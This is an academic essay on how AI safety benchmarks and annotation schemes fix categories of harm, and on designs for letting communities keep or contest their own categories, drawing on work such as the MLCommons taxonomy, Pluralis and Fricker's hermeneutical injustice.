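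*IndoSafety* (2025) takes five risk areas unchanged from earlier work and adds a sixth for "region-specific sensitivities", which includes the erasure of cultural heritage. This lets annotators record that harm, but it also implies that the five inherited areas are general and that only the sixth is specific to a region.

A "not applicable" option is ambiguous. An annotator who ticks it for "is this street inclusive?" may mean that the picture shows too little to judge, that the question makes no sense for an empty road, or that inclusiveness is not something a street can have. Only the last is an ontological disagreement with the form. In the Montreal street study, Mushkani found that people and AI models used the option differently, which affected the models' scores.

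### Definitions and excuses

A definition can settle a question about what exists as well as a question about wording. Vidgen and colleagues excluded from violent crimes any harm that "cannot actually occur", such as violence against fictional characters, historical figures or fantastical creatures. A villager who thinks that a certain tree is a spirit would reject the assumption that everyone agrees about what can occur. In version 1.0, a chatbot may make false and damaging statements about anyone who has been dead for at least 25 years. The Muslim jurists who held that the Prophet's right to honour continues after his death would not accept that limit. (The definition does not cover someone who died ten years ago, who is neither living nor dead for long enough.)

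Annotators can still disagree about borderline cases, such as whether a statement is verifiably false, but they would have to break the annotation rules to use their labels to dispute whether the long dead can be wronged.

Fixed definitions also prevent people who would benefit from a more lenient local definition from using it as an excuse. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge that societies and legal systems disagree about when childhood ends, but they set the limit for child sexual exploitation at 18 everywhere. A company whose chatbot encouraged the abuse of a 16-year-old could not defend the chatbot by claiming that she counts as an adult where the user lives.

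### Telling annotators whose view to apply

Ghosh and colleagues instruct annotators to apply the policy whatever their personal views and beliefs. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, called this approach prescriptive. It aims to encode one belief consistently, as a social media company needs to do when it enforces its rules. The alternative, which they called descriptive, asks annotators for their own views to record how those views vary. They argued that dataset creators should openly choose one approach, because many datasets neither applied a single rule consistently nor showed clearly what different people think.

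They demonstrated the difference with 200 Twitter posts and three groups of 20 annotators. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group received detailed guidelines and decided whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the prescriptive question but received only a short definition.

| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
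|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Prescriptive question, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Like Krippendorff's alpha, Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement. Here it is only 0.20 despite 73.9 per cent agreement, because the annotators gave most posts the same label and so would have agreed about 67 per cent of the time by chance.

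Members of the control group agreed with each other no more than those who gave personal opinions, so a short definition did little to stop annotators from using their own concepts of hate. Detailed guidelines did much more to stop this. The high kappa under those guidelines shows that 20 people can learn to apply one rule, but not that they came to share a concept of hatefulness or thought the rule was right. Similarly, our annotator would agree with her colleagues that the wombat script was acceptable under the policy, and the data would not show that she thought it was a wrong.

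Röttger and colleagues defend the prescriptive approach partly on grounds of accountability. Written guidelines make the belief behind a dataset visible, so outsiders can challenge or reject it. Janke could point to the exact definition of hate that excludes her complaint, which she could not do if the dataset were built from the unexplained opinions of anonymous workers.

The descriptive approach lets annotators use their own concept of hate, so it can show that people draw the boundary differently. But everyone in the descriptive group still had to answer yes or no to whether a post was hateful. Someone who thought a post dishonoured the dead, but without hatred, could either call it hateful anyway or say no. If she said no, her answer would look the same as one from someone who saw nothing wrong with the post. Asking more people, or a more varied group, would produce more answers to the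 same question.

### From many labels to one score

Dataset creators often combine several annotators' labels by majority vote. Suppose that one annotator in ten thinks a reply is harmful, and that three annotators picked at random judge it. The chance that at least two of them call it harmful is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

When the majority decides each label, a view held by 10 per cent of annotators wins less than 3 per cent of the time. If a dataset's creators keep every individual label, later users can still see that a minority disagreed, though they won't know whether it has a different category of harm or gives more weight to the same category. If the creators publish only the majority's label, nobody can recover the disagreement from the data.

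Developers then use the labels to train a classifier, a program that sorts new replies into the listed categories. MLCommons uses a group of language models to check whether each reply violates its policy, and has people rate a small share of the replies to measure the models' accuracy. The models' ratings can differ from one another or from the human ratings on whether a reply counts as hate, but the models cannot add a category. If one of them flagged the wombat script as a wrong to Aboriginal people, the developers would have to treat the flag as an error, because the policy permits the script.

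Developers train a reward model to predict which replies people prefer, then use its scores to train a chatbot. The model gives each reply a single number, which leaves out even the names of the categories. A low number might mean that annotators found the reply insulting, badly written or too long, and the reason makes no difference to the chatbot's training.

MLCommons finally grades each system on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent, based on how its violation rate compares with that of reference models. The remaining disagreements are about weights, such as whether a buyer should care more about privacy or self-harm, and the results for each category help with that. But a chatbot that wrote a false Aboriginal presenter for every user who asked would not receive a lower grade for doing so.

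Without a fixed list, a buyer could not compare two chatbots. If one company tested for hate as Aboriginal Australians understand it and another tested for hate as American courts do, the better score might reflect only the easier definition. A fixed policy also makes testing fast enough to be useful. Judging 12,000 replies by hand is slow and hard to repeat consistently, and new models appear every few weeks. Ghosh and colleagues present their physical and non-physical hazards as a minimum for all regions, to which developers may add stricter rules. That position is easy to defend, but a buyer may read "Excellent" as a judgment about safety in general.

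### Ontological flattening

Mushkani's term "ontological flattening" is meant to identify when this kind of simplification goes wrong. It happens when a contested meaning becomes a technical category that passes for neutral and is hard to challenge. To diagnose it, one has to establish four things:

- People contest the original concept, or its meaning depends on context or history.
- The AI system fixes the concept in a restricted category, a proxy, a rule for combining answers, or a benchmark target.
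- Disagreement, uncertainty, abstentions or context disappear, become noise, or are no longer available to later users.
- The people affected have no meaningful power to contest or revise the choice, either before or after the system is in use.

Bias is different from a missing label. A test for bias checks whether a system's outputs are wrong or uneven by the standard of its own labels. A filter that caught insults against Aboriginal people less often than insults against others would be biased. If it caught both equally well but had no label for taking a people's identity, any fault would lie in the set of labels rather than in bias in this sense.

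Every AI system has to simplify, and Mushkani considers this legitimate when designers limit a system's scope, document their reasons, keep a record of dissent and known alternatives, and give the people affected a right to revision or appeal. MLCommons meets some of these conditions. Vidgen and colleagues published their reasons, exclusions and known limitations, and anyone may join the working group. But Ghosh and colleagues say that its members are mainly researchers and engineers, and being allowed to attend a meeting does not give anyone a right to a reply. The charge of flattening hardly applies to nerve gas, a category few people contest, but it is more plausible for hate and defamation.

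Mushkani's most detailed example is a project that trained an image generator to depict inclusive public spaces. Over two years, people from 30 community organisations proposed 634 concepts, which the project reduced in workshops to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. Participants then made 37,710 pairwise comparisons of images from a set of 13,462. The researchers used majority votes to turn these judgments into pairs of preferred and rejected images, and trained the generator on those pairs. In tests, people chose its images more often than the original model's, but gave a neutral answer in many comparisons.

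Suppose a participant had proposed "a place where nobody tells me to move on". The workshop might reasonably file this under inclusivity, which also covers much else. She is then asked which of two pictures looks better, but no picture shows what the security guards do. If she answers "neutral" for that reason, her answer looks the same as one from someone who liked both pictures equally. When the majority prefers the picture with more benches, the generator learns to draw benches.

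Reducing 634 concepts to six may not have lost anything important. Many of the 634 may have been near-duplicates, such as "ramps" and "no steps", and community members took part in the process. It would help more to know whether participants recognised their own concepts in the six, and what they meant by "neutral".

Mushkani's paper combines a selective literature review, 11 expert interviews and three of the author's earlier projects, but it does not test its thesis experimentally. Mushkani acknowledges that choosing cases for their relevance risks confirming one's expectations. An experiment could train two image generators on the same comparisons, one using majority votes and the other using separate predictions for each criterion and preserving neutral answers. If the people who proposed the original concepts could see no difference between the resulting images, flattening would matter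 less in practice than the theory suggests.

### Translating one schema into another

Each dataset has its own categories, so researchers who want to compare datasets need a crosswalk, a table that maps one schema's categories onto another's. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) made one for *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, their audit of 21 resources in Hausa, Swahili and French. The resources used at least ten mismatched schemes, ranging from a simple choice between "offensive" and "not offensive" to a hierarchy of twelve hazards. The auditors mapped these schemes onto six categories: hate speech, harassment, self-harm, extremism, sexual content and misinformation.

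The auditors classified each label by its definition and ignored its name. One Hausa dataset's "offensive" label covered both hate speech and harassment, so they entered it under both and recorded the split. They left some labels outside the six categories, including all those from a Swahili exercise that tested whether AI agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Another project had written Hausa prompts about physical violence against particular people. The auditors had limited extremism to ideological or communal violence, so these prompts did not count towards Hausa's coverage of any harm, even though they had revealed a serious problem. Models refused about 90 per cent of them in English but only about 40 per cent in Hausa.

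Onuoha and colleagues kept each dataset's original labels beside their own, so readers can undo a mapping they disagree with. They did not check the mapping with native speakers, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

They also found that translated datasets usually inherited taxonomies first written in English. In one multinational dataset, Kenyan fact-checkers had to decide whether passages were derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous, and their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.13. Onuoha and colleagues take such low agreement as evidence that the categories do not match distinctions the annotators share. That is plausible, but a graded scale of severity is also harder to apply than a yes-or-no label. Another dataset, developed by African researchers, used one set of three labels for both Hausa and Swahili, yet kappa was 0.75 in Hausa and 0.55 in Swahili, so something other than the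 labels must also affect agreement.

A better test may be to compare the labels in several Swahili datasets that contain some of the same tweets but use different taxonomies. This could show how much a judgment of harm depends on the tweet and how much on the taxonomy.

The audit also shows why a common list is useful. Its most worrying result is that none of the resources had a self-harm label for Hausa, in either original or translated material. Finding this gap required first choosing a self-harm category and then looking for it everywhere.

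### Harms that the safety agenda does not name

A taxonomy of chatbot replies can include only harms that a reply can cause. Liz Orembo, who works on technology policy in Kenya, argues in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026) that the international discussion of AI safety has a similar limit. Orembo distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system is capable of, such as deceiving people or helping to make a biological weapon. Deployment risks come from interactions between a system, the institution using it and the surrounding society. Orembo's examples include credit scoring that excludes informal workers, a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot meaningfully refuse, and an automated welfare system with no right of appeal.

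A model could pass every safety test and then cause these harms without changing. Orembo adds that safety frameworks tend to assume working courts, data protection authorities and a strong press. A company that publishes a damaging test result may face consequences where these institutions exist, but publication may achieve nothing where they don't. At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, the session on safety dealt with making national frameworks compatible, which left little room to ask what safety meant.

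Orembo gives examples but no measurements, so the article doesn't show how common these harms are compared with model risks. Most of the examples also involve familiar kinds of harm. A London judge would understand what is wrong with cutting off someone's benefits without a chance to appeal. The disagreement is over whether this is a problem of AI safety, since someone could argue that it belongs to welfare law or consumer protection instead.

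Governments have given their AI safety institutes money, staff and access to models for the problems that they call safety, so arguing over the word is also a way of arguing over who gets help. This makes the argument a metalinguistic negotiation in Plunkett and Sundell's sense. The choice of name would matter little if other institutions dealt with the harms that the safety institutes leave out, but in a country with weak courts and no effective regulator, nobody may deal with them.

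## Ways to keep more than one set of categories in an AI system

A developer who wants a chatbot to reflect disagreement can vary the chatbot's answers or change the categories those answers rely on. Researchers in pluralistic alignment have concentrated on the answers. They have developed three goals, and a model can meet any of them without changing its categories.

### Three ways to vary the answers

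In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) explain the three goals using the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

- Overton pluralism means covering the range of views that people actually hold. The model's reply might explain the case for expanding broadly, for expanding with exemptions and for keeping current access.
- Steerable pluralism means following a stated perspective faithfully. If a user asks the model to put access for people with limited mobility first, its reply should do so consistently.
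- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as some population gives it. If residents split 50, 30 and 20 per cent over the three policies, so should the model's answers.

Wu and Bodhwani write the distributional goal as P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g). For question x and group g, the model (M) should give answer y about as often as the humans (H) do.

Suppose some of the 20 per cent who want to keep current access live on a street that their families have always used for funeral processions. They think the street belongs to the dead as much as to the living, and that the city has no right to reallocate it. A model that gives their answer 20 per cent of the time matches the survey but leaves out their reason. A reply that covers all three policies, or one that puts people with limited mobility first, can also leave it out, because both can treat a street purely as a way of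 getting about.

These goals do not require fixed categories. In the diagnosis case, an Overton reply could explain that some communities think the news belongs to the family, and a user could ask the model to reason from that premise. But someone has to know about the premise to include it, and a safety filter would still check the reply against its usual list of categories. Distributional pluralism is harder to adapt to new categories because it needs a set of answers to count. Mushkani describes systems with varied answers and fixed categories as "pluralistic at the output layer but monistic at the ontological layer".

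A model can match a population's overall opinion perfectly and still be wrong about who holds which view. Suppose communities A and B are the same size, and 80 per cent of A but only 20 per cent of B think that telling the family first is a breach of confidence. Overall, 50 per cent think so. A model that swaps the two communities' figures also gets 50 per cent overall, but it is wrong about each community by 60 points. Wu and Bodhwani use these figures to argue that researchers must say whose opinions they are trying to match. Of the 70 works they reviewed, only 29 specified both a pluralistic goal and a measured human population of the kinds the review compared.

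### A separate rating for taboos

A developer can add to the existing categories. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark of 6,448 prompts from Bangladesh, India, Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan. Each prompt pairs a short text with a picture, and neither is meant to be a problem by itself. In one example, a user asks "Should I gift this?" and attaches a picture of a clock. In Chinese, "giving a clock" sounds almost the same as "attending a funeral", so the gift is taboo.

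Teams from each country wrote the prompts with local law, religion and custom in mind, and human translators put them into local languages. Three AI models then replied. Three annotators who knew the country gave a sample of the replies separate ratings for safety and cultural appropriateness. A reply was unsafe if it encouraged or enabled material harm, illegal acts or physical danger in that country. It was inappropriate if it violated etiquette, moral standards, religious taboos, superstitions or other social norms. Encouraging someone to give the clock is safe but inappropriate. Encouraging a traveller to pack an e-cigarette for Singapore is unsafe, because importing one is illegal there.

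The appropriateness rating can catch failures that the safety rating misses. On the English prompts for Pakistan, one model scored 0 for safety violations but 0.41 for inappropriateness. These scores are rough because they came from an automated judge made up of several language models. On systems with few violations, the judge missed 61 to 68 per cent of the violations that people had identified. Parrish and colleagues therefore recommend using the judge to sort and analyse replies, not to replace local annotators.

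Agreement among the annotators varied by country. Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.91 in Bangladesh and Singapore, but between 0.35 and 0.65 in Taiwan, Pakistan and India. In Korea it was above 0.9 for English prompts and about 0.5 for Korean ones. Language may not explain that gap, because different people rated the two sets. A contractor recruited the annotators for the English prompts, while nine members of the research team, eight of them graduate students, rated the Korean ones.

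High agreement may also reflect who took part. Singapore had Malay and Tamil groups of annotators but no Chinese group, although the taboo about clocks is Chinese. In India, everyone who rated the Hindi and Tamil replies was Hindu. A rating for "India" or "Singapore" can therefore leave out the people who care most about a particular taboo.

### Whether a taboo is a harm

Calling the gift of a clock "inappropriate" but not "harmful" is fair if the people who observe the taboo think the gift is rude. If they think it brings death closer, whoever applies the label sides against them by assuming that the gift cannot cause material harm.

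The way Parrish and colleagues divide the categories favours the sceptic. They adapted the safety list from the MLCommons taxonomy and describe it as covering globally recognised harms, while the cultural list covers regional norms that safety taxonomies leave out. A customer who asks only whether a model is safe will not learn whether it recommends clocks as gifts in Taiwan. The division also depends on local law. If Taiwan banned gifts of clocks, recommending one would count as unsafe, although the gift would affect the recipient no differently than it does now.

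The five-point scale for inappropriateness has a similar bias. Its lower levels cover replies that cause "eye-rolls, not outrage", and its higher levels include replies that cause public outrage or serious loss of face. The scale mostly measures how upset people would be. Someone who thinks a botched funeral rite injures the dead would say the main injury is to the dead, even if none of the living were upset. Mahmood made a similar complaint about courts that treated the injury caused by the Danish cartoons as a threat to public order.

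There is still a good case for separate ratings. If annotators had to call the reply about the clock harmful, developers might train models to refuse ordinary questions about gifts. A single label for everything objectionable would also not distinguish a social blunder from instructions for building a bomb.

People do sometimes report omens as harms when a form prompts them to. In *Going PLACES*, the project on image generators, a student in Karnataka used the "other" box to object to a monitor lizard inside a house, saying people believe it is very bad when one enters. Students in Ghana objected to Ga fishermen fishing on a Tuesday, which is taboo. But the form was about harm, which encouraged the students to use that word, just as the instructions in Pluralis discourage annotators from using it for a taboo. The students may also have been reporting other people's beliefs.

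A fairer form would have annotators first state what was wrong with the reply and who, if anyone, would suffer, and only then decide whether to call it a harm. Some annotators would probably put the clock under safety and others under etiquette. That disagreement would be worth recording, but a developer could not tell from it how the model should reply. *Going PLACES* does not settle that question either.

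### Rewriting a general list in local terms

In *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024) propose rewriting general lists of harms for each setting in which people use AI. They take the word "vernacularization" from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who studied how communities adapt human rights to their own circumstances. Vernacularization goes further than translating a fixed list into local words, because the community decides what to take from the list and how to change it.

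Their example is education. They identify four ways in which schools differ from the rest of society: they have their own norms of privacy, give teachers special authority, depend on social relationships, and aim to transform pupils and society. They then apply these differences to the general category of misinformation, which covers false or poor information that gives people false beliefs. For schools, the category becomes "accuracy, authenticity and treatment harms", which includes weaker relationships between pupils and teachers, less trust in teaching, and lost opportunities for pupils to change themselves.

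Some of this leaves the categories unchanged. If a chatbot teaches a pupil the wrong date and she fails her history exam, the failed exam is a further effect of a harm that the general list already covers. Kennedy and Vargas Campos give the same harm more weight when they argue that misinformation is worse in schools than elsewhere. Damage to the relationship between pupil and teacher is a better candidate for a new category, because it could last after the pupil has learned the right date.

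They acknowledge that the method takes time and money, and that communities which researchers have mistreated may not want to take part. The Havasupai would have good reason to refuse. The example also does not fully follow their method. They wrote it themselves, drawing on research about education, and did not have teachers or pupils rewrite the list. They call it one plausible result and report no trial in a school.

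Later projects have produced local lists without fully testing the proposal. *AfriGuard* (2026) has ten safety categories intended for African languages and settings. They draw on an existing benchmark, the policies of companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, and the advice and published work of two experts on AI ethics and governance in Africa. This adapts a general list to a region, but two experts cannot represent the many communities that would use it.

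*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) builds a taxonomy from what people wrote about AI on Reddit. The taxonomy includes grief over the loss of a discontinued AI companion, which had no direct equivalent in any expert taxonomy the researchers reviewed. It also distinguishes four kinds of privacy harm where MIT's well-known repository of AI risks has one. But a list based on complaints will miss harms that people suffer without knowing the cause. People on Reddit seldom mentioned environmental damage or concentrations of power, perhaps because they find it hard to connect such problems with a particular product.

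In a proper trial of vernacularization, teachers and pupils would rewrite the list, then judge the same chatbot replies with both their version and the general one. The rewriting would be worth the extra work if their version revealed serious failures that the general one did not. If it mainly renamed the same failures, a translation might be enough.

### Two sets of labels on one record

A rewritten list of categories usually replaces the old one, but libraries often keep more than one list in use. A standard catalogue record has room for many subject headings, each with a code for the list it comes from. Libraries in New Zealand can therefore describe a book with both Library of Congress headings and Ngā Upoko Tukutuku, the Māori Subject Headings, which Māori librarians helped develop so that readers could search by Māori concepts.

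The two lists do not match term for term. People often translate *whakapapa* as "genealogy", but it also covers the descent of gods, mountains, plants and animals, and so connects people with the land. A library that allowed only the English heading would have to file a book about a mountain's ancestry with the family trees or somewhere else. With both headings, readers can find the book either way, and the cataloguer does not have to decide which heading describes it correctly.

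A crosswalk between such lists has to record how well the terms match. SKOS, a common web standard for vocabularies, distinguishes exact and close matches from matches with a broader or narrower term. A librarian could record "genealogy" as narrower than *whakapapa* so that nobody mistakes them for synonyms. A term with no counterpart can stay unmatched.

*KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean safety benchmark, maps the 13 scenarios of an earlier benchmark onto its own taxonomy, which sorts risks by how they cause harm rather than by topic. It argues that this removes overlaps and gives each risk one clear place. This makes results easier to compare, but it still leaves a single set of categories.

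Archives can also let communities add their own rules about how to use a record. In 1890, the anthropologist Jesse Walter Fewkes recorded Passamaquoddy people in Maine on wax cylinders, which are now in the Library of Congress. The online records for these cylinders carry Traditional Knowledge Labels, which the Passamaquoddy adapted from templates by the organisation Local Contexts. One label marks the material as not for sale. The library keeps its own description and rights statement beside the labels. The labels have no legal force in themselves, so they depend on people choosing to respect them.

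A safety dataset could handle the script about wombats in the same way. One column would contain the MLCommons label, "acceptable", and another would contain a label from a list maintained by Aboriginal people, such as "uses our identity without permission". The crosswalk would show that the Aboriginal label had no equivalent among the MLCommons categories, and developers could count how often replies labelled "acceptable" also received it.

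The main drawback is the extra work. Annotators would have to label the data twice, and somebody would have to update the crosswalk whenever either list changed. *Astra* (2026), an Indian ontology of AI risks, describes measures that would help but were still only planned when the paper appeared: version control, permanent identifiers for categories, public comments, glossaries in several languages, and WhatsApp voice notes for reporting new incidents and local terms.

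### Cooperating without a shared concept

Communities can sometimes work together without deciding whose categories are right. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer (1989) studied how a zoology museum in Berkeley worked in the early twentieth century. Its director wanted evidence about how environments affect evolution, amateur collectors wanted to preserve California's nature, and trappers wanted to be paid. They cooperated by using what Star and Griesemer called boundary objects, which are flexible enough to serve each group's purposes but stable enough for all of them to recognise.

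One boundary object was a map of California. The amateurs' and biologists' maps had the same outline, but the amateurs' maps showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps showed ecological "life zones". Another was the standard form for recording specimens. A trapper could give the biologists what they needed by writing down where and when he caught an animal, even if he had never heard of a life zone.

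A milk bank's register can work the same way. A doctor can use it to trace a contaminated donation, and a family can use it to find out whom their child may not marry. Both need to know whose milk each baby drank, but they do not have to agree on whether sharing a donor makes babies siblings.

Kabbach and Herbelot (2021), in *Avoiding Conflict*, used computer models to question whether communication requires shared concepts. Each model learned what words mean from the words that appeared near them in a collection of texts. Models trained on different collections represented speakers with different experiences. They then adjusted which dimensions of meaning a model used, so that its similarity scores for certain words came closer to human ratings. Better agreement on those words did not consistently make the models' whole systems of concepts more alike. Kabbach and Herbelot conclude that communication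 may be more a matter of avoiding conflict than of maximising agreement. The experiment supports this idea only indirectly, because the models did not hold conversations.

A complaint form could be a useful boundary object for an AI company. It might ask for the chatbot's exact reply, the date, and what the person wants the company to do. The safety team could use the form to look for breaches of its policy, and an Aboriginal organisation could use it to track invented presenters, without the two needing a common definition of harm.

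But a boundary object can also hide a disagreement that causes trouble later. The Yshiro and the officials in Paraguay both accepted that hunting should be "sustainable", but their agreement lasted about two months. Unlike the museum's form, which specified exactly what trappers had to record, the word did not settle what the hunters had to do. Boundary objects are safest when they make each side's tasks clear and leave only the concepts open.

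### Merging categories by vote

Some decisions require a single answer. A filter, for example, must either block a reply or let it through. In *Ontology merging as social choice*, Porello and Endriss (2014) use methods from voting theory to study how to combine several people's ontologies into one. Each person contributes a set of statements, including definitions and claims about particular cases, and a rule determines which statements go into the collective ontology.

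Suppose Nora asks a chatbot to help write the article about her father, and three people vote on whether this disclosure is a harm. They consider only one possible harm, shame, so they all agree that r is true exactly when p and q are both true.

| | p: exposing a family to shame is a harm | q: this disclosure does so | r: this disclosure is a harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
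| Carla | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Ben thinks that shaming a family is a harm, but that the article does not expose Nora's relatives to shame because they will never hear about it. Carla thinks the article exposes the family to shame, but that shame is not a harm. Each voter is consistent, but the majority is inconsistent because it accepts p and q while rejecting r, which follows from them.

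The outcome depends on what the three people vote on. If they vote only on r, the chatbot may help Nora, and nobody learns that most of them regard shaming a family as a harm. If they vote on p and q and deduce r, the filter blocks the request, although two of the three think the disclosure is harmless. A vote on r also combines two different disagreements, since Carla rejects the category and Ben thinks it does not apply to this case.

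Porello and Endriss distinguish leaving a statement out of an ontology from denying it, which matters when people have different categories. If Ben and Carla merely left r out, the collective ontology would contain p and q, and anyone could deduce r from them. It would be incomplete but not contradictory. A contradiction would arise only if the voters also considered a statement such as "this disclosure is harmless". Ben and Carla would accept it, so the majority would accept it along with p and q.

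If a developer counts every unticked box as a "no", people who lack a category will appear to have rejected it. For example, someone may leave the box for harm to families unticked because they have never thought of a family as something that can be harmed.

Majority voting can also miss a point everyone agrees on. Suppose three annotators accept that "harm", "injury" and "damage" mean the same thing. One labels a reply "harm", another "injury" and the third "damage". All three labels imply that the reply is a harm, but each gets only one vote, so none has a majority.

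Porello and Endriss prove that no simple change to the voting rule will solve this. They consider four requirements:

- The rule counts every person equally.
- It treats every statement alike.
- Whether it accepts a statement depends only on who included that statement.
- Anything that follows from every person's ontology also follows from the collective one.

For some sets of statements, only two rules meet all four requirements. One accepts any statement that at least one person accepts, and the other accepts every statement on the agenda. The example with three labels shows why, because a rule can preserve the point everyone agrees on there only by accepting a label that gets one vote. If the rule treats all statements alike, it must also accept any other statement that gets one vote. In Nora's case, it would accept both that the disclosure is a harm and that it is harmless.

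A designer therefore has to give up at least one requirement. For example, the group could stop treating all statements alike and settle its definitions before it votes on cases. Even then, majority voting is guaranteed to be consistent only if every possible contradiction can be traced to no more than two statements about cases, and the contradiction over Nora's article involves three.

Porello and Endriss also assume that everyone already uses the same vocabulary, and they describe their procedures as building blocks, too simple for real use. Their method cannot detect that a hospital and a jurist mean different things by "sibling". Somebody would first have to give the two concepts different names. The merged ontology could then contain both without contradiction, as a library record can contain two headings, but a vote would not have decided which concept should determine who may marry.

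### Who may change the list

Each of these designs leaves open who controls the categories. Pluralistic Lifecycle Governance, Mushkani's proposal for auditing this, has five dimensions:

- Ontological openness: affected people can contest the categories, labels, proxies and metrics.
- Epistemic inclusion: several kinds of knowledge count as evidence, including people's own experience.
- Procedural authority: participants have the right to make some decisions, and do more than give advice.
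- Evaluation pluralism: reports preserve disagreement, abstentions, neutral answers and information about reliability.
- Lifecycle accountability: these commitments continue after release, through monitoring and revision, until the system is retired.

Auditors mark each dimension as documented, partially documented, absent or unknown rather than giving it a score, and they record the evidence. If they disagree, they record the disagreement instead of averaging their answers. A published list of labels shows what the categories are, but not whether anyone outside the company could have changed them. A workshop is evidence that people were able to speak, but it shows that they had authority only if the developers had to act on what they said or respond to it.

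The dimension of procedural authority distinguishes powers that developers might otherwise lump together as "participation". Suppose Janke objects that the definition of hate does not cover the use of a people's identity. A consultation would let her explain her objection. A right of appeal would require a named person to answer it. A right to pause a release would let her block the benchmark's publication until somebody had dealt with it. An auditor of Pluralis could similarly ask whether a Taiwanese annotator had any way to get the clock moved to the safety list.

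These rights are expensive to provide. Mushkani calls for paid participation, translation and accessible meetings, and warns that communities can grow tired of being consulted. Developers would also have to keep answering objections after release, when the original team might have moved on.

Mushkani states that the framework is not a validated instrument. Two auditors might reach different conclusions about the same system, and there is no evidence yet that an audit leads to better decisions. Mushkani proposes that independent raters try the framework on other people's systems and check whether it changes what organisations buy and document, how people use appeals, and whether developers revise their systems.

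## How far category pluralism should go

Giving people power over a system's categories takes time and money, so it needs a justification. The usual one starts with the case of Carmita Wood, who quit her job at an American university because a professor harassed her. When she applied for unemployment insurance, she had to explain why she left, but neither she nor the form had a term for what he had done. *Hermeneutical injustice distortion and conceptual aptness* recounts that she gave "personal reasons" and did not get the insurance. She later met other women with similar experiences, and together they came up with the term "sexual harassment".

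The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls what happened to Wood a hermeneutical injustice. Some groups have less than a fair chance to contribute to the concepts that everyone shares. Their members may then be unable to make sense of an experience, or to get others to make sense of it. Applied to institutions, the argument for category pluralism goes like this:

1. An institution can wrong people by having no category for an injury they have suffered.
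2. A fixed set of categories can cause this.
3. Institutions have workable ways of letting more than one set of categories count.
4. Institutions should avoid wronging people when they can do so at a reasonable cost.
5. So they should let more than one set of categories count, where the cost is reasonable.

### When a missing category is an injustice

Most missing categories do no one an injustice. For example, an insurer doesn't treat astrologers unjustly by having no code for bad horoscopes. On Fricker's account, a missing category is an injustice only if it is missing because some people lacked a fair share in making the common concepts.

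Wood's case also differs from most of the disputes in this report because she lacked the concept herself, whereas Terri Janke knew what was wrong with the invented Aboriginal presenter. The philosophers José Medina, Rebecca Mason and Kristie Dotson objected that Fricker's account left out groups like Janke's, which have their own concepts but can't get outsiders to understand them. Fricker replies in *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance* (2016) that the gap need only be in the concepts that nearly everyone shares. One of her examples is the children of Caribbean migrants in post-war Britain. White Britons thought in terms of accepting or rejecting the newcomers, who considered themselves citizens already and so didn't think Britain had that choice.

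Goetze (2018), in *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*, supports Fricker by arguing that both kinds of case involve the same basic harm. The harm is that an important experience makes no sense at a crucial moment, either to the person who had it or to someone who needs to understand it.

This gives people a claim to be heard, but not to agreement. Andrew March did Saba Mahmood no hermeneutical injustice when he rejected her conclusions about the Danish cartoons, because he understood her account of the injury they did. The annotator who had to mark the wombat script "acceptable" has a different complaint, since her colleagues might fully understand her. It is closer to what Dotson calls contributory injustice. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) describes this as dismissing marginalised people's interpretations or forcing them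 through a dominant framework.

Fixed categories can prolong and worsen hermeneutical injustice, but they do not always create it. *Equity Bias* (2026) argues that AI systems commit this injustice when they lack the concepts to interpret marginalised experiences. Fricker (2017), in *Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice*, traces it to unequal social power and expects it to continue even when individual listeners do their best. An "other" box would not have given Wood the words she needed. The insurance form still preserved a gap it had not created, and made the consequences worse. A schema can also block a concept that a community already has, as in Janke's case.

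On Fricker's account, all of this can happen without anyone being to blame. That claim is harder to defend once someone has explained what is missing. *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice* argues that Fricker overlooked "willful hermeneutical ignorance", in which powerful people decline to learn from concepts that others have already developed. A company that received Janke's objection and never considered it would come close to doing this.

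Developers can keep two sets of labels or let communities rewrite a list, but nobody has shown how much better the resulting decisions are. Some communities also don't want outsiders to have their concepts. Fricker quotes the writer Alice Walker, who grew up in the segregated American South. Walker's parents taught their children to think of white people as morally stunted, and discussed white people as if they were the weather. The community gained strength and some safety by keeping this understanding to itself. Collecting such concepts for a dataset could take both away, so developers should ask first.

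With these changes, the argument supports a duty to listen for missing categories, record them if the people concerned want that, and give reasons when rejecting any. It does not show that every category should influence every decision.

### Categories that deny equal standing

Suppose residents of a street regard people of a certain caste as polluting, so they count it as a harm when a family of that caste moves in. An AI system that gave their category of harm any influence would treat the family's presence as a harm to the neighbours.

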